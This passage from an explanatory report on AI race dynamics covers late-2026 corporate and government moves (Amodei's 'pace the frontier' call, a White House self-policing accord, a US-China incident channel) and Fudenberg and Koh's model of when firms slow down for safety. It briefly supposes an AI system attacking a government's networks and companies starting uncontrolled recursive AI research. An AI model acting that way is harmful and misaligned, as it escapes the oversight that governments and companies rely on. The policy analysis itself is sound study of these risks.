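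The two approaches conflict over data centres, so a government can't fully follow both. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, hide and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody can disable it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid defences that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because rivals can't deter a project they can't sabotage.

### What companies and governments did in late 2026

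Dario Amodei has described AI development both as a contest to win and as something to slow down. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use export controls and supply chains to shut out autocracies. In September, he called on developers to "pace the frontier", which meant slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up.

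*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that other company leaders soon backed Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies that were already ahead. ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, reported that Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei's call treats rapid progress as a shared danger, but these two promises are about letting outsiders observe, and neither company committed to a particular pace.

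Fudenberg and Koh, two economists, ask whether profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced system is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Pausing does not remove the risk until safety research has caught up.

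Two firms that start level with safety do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing if the effective risk of disaster from racing is at least

(1 − g) × (α − β)

Here α − β is the growth rate of profits when both firms race, and g is the speed of safety research divided by the firms' top speed. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety research moves at half that speed, pacing is better for both firms once the risk exceeds 5% a year.

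That doesn't guarantee that firms will choose pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only pacing when it is high. In between, both are stable, so two firms can keep racing because each expects the other to. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely, though racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms do.

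Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from cheating. The promises about outside evaluators therefore matter somewhat, even though they set no speed limit. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. But the firms they model compete for profits that rise gradually with ability, and a state that expected permanent dominance would have a much stronger reason to cheat.

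The US government has mostly treated AI as a prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning, and judges that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is correct, the United States could, by racing, create the rival it fears.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It leaves each company to manage dangerous AI. Its reported terms do not limit autonomous AI research, so a company could comply and still start a recursion.

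Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). These measures come closest to treating AI as a shared danger between states. An incident channel would let one government ask whether an AI system's attack on its networks was deliberate before retaliating, but neither government would learn from it whether the other had started a recursion.

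Chan and colleagues want governments to require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how they oversee it, and any incidents involving their internal systems. Current rules either don't cover AI that companies use only internally or don't specify what to report. The reports would go to a company's own government and to auditors. They would reassure a rival only if the two governments shared at least some of what they learned and each believed what the other sent.
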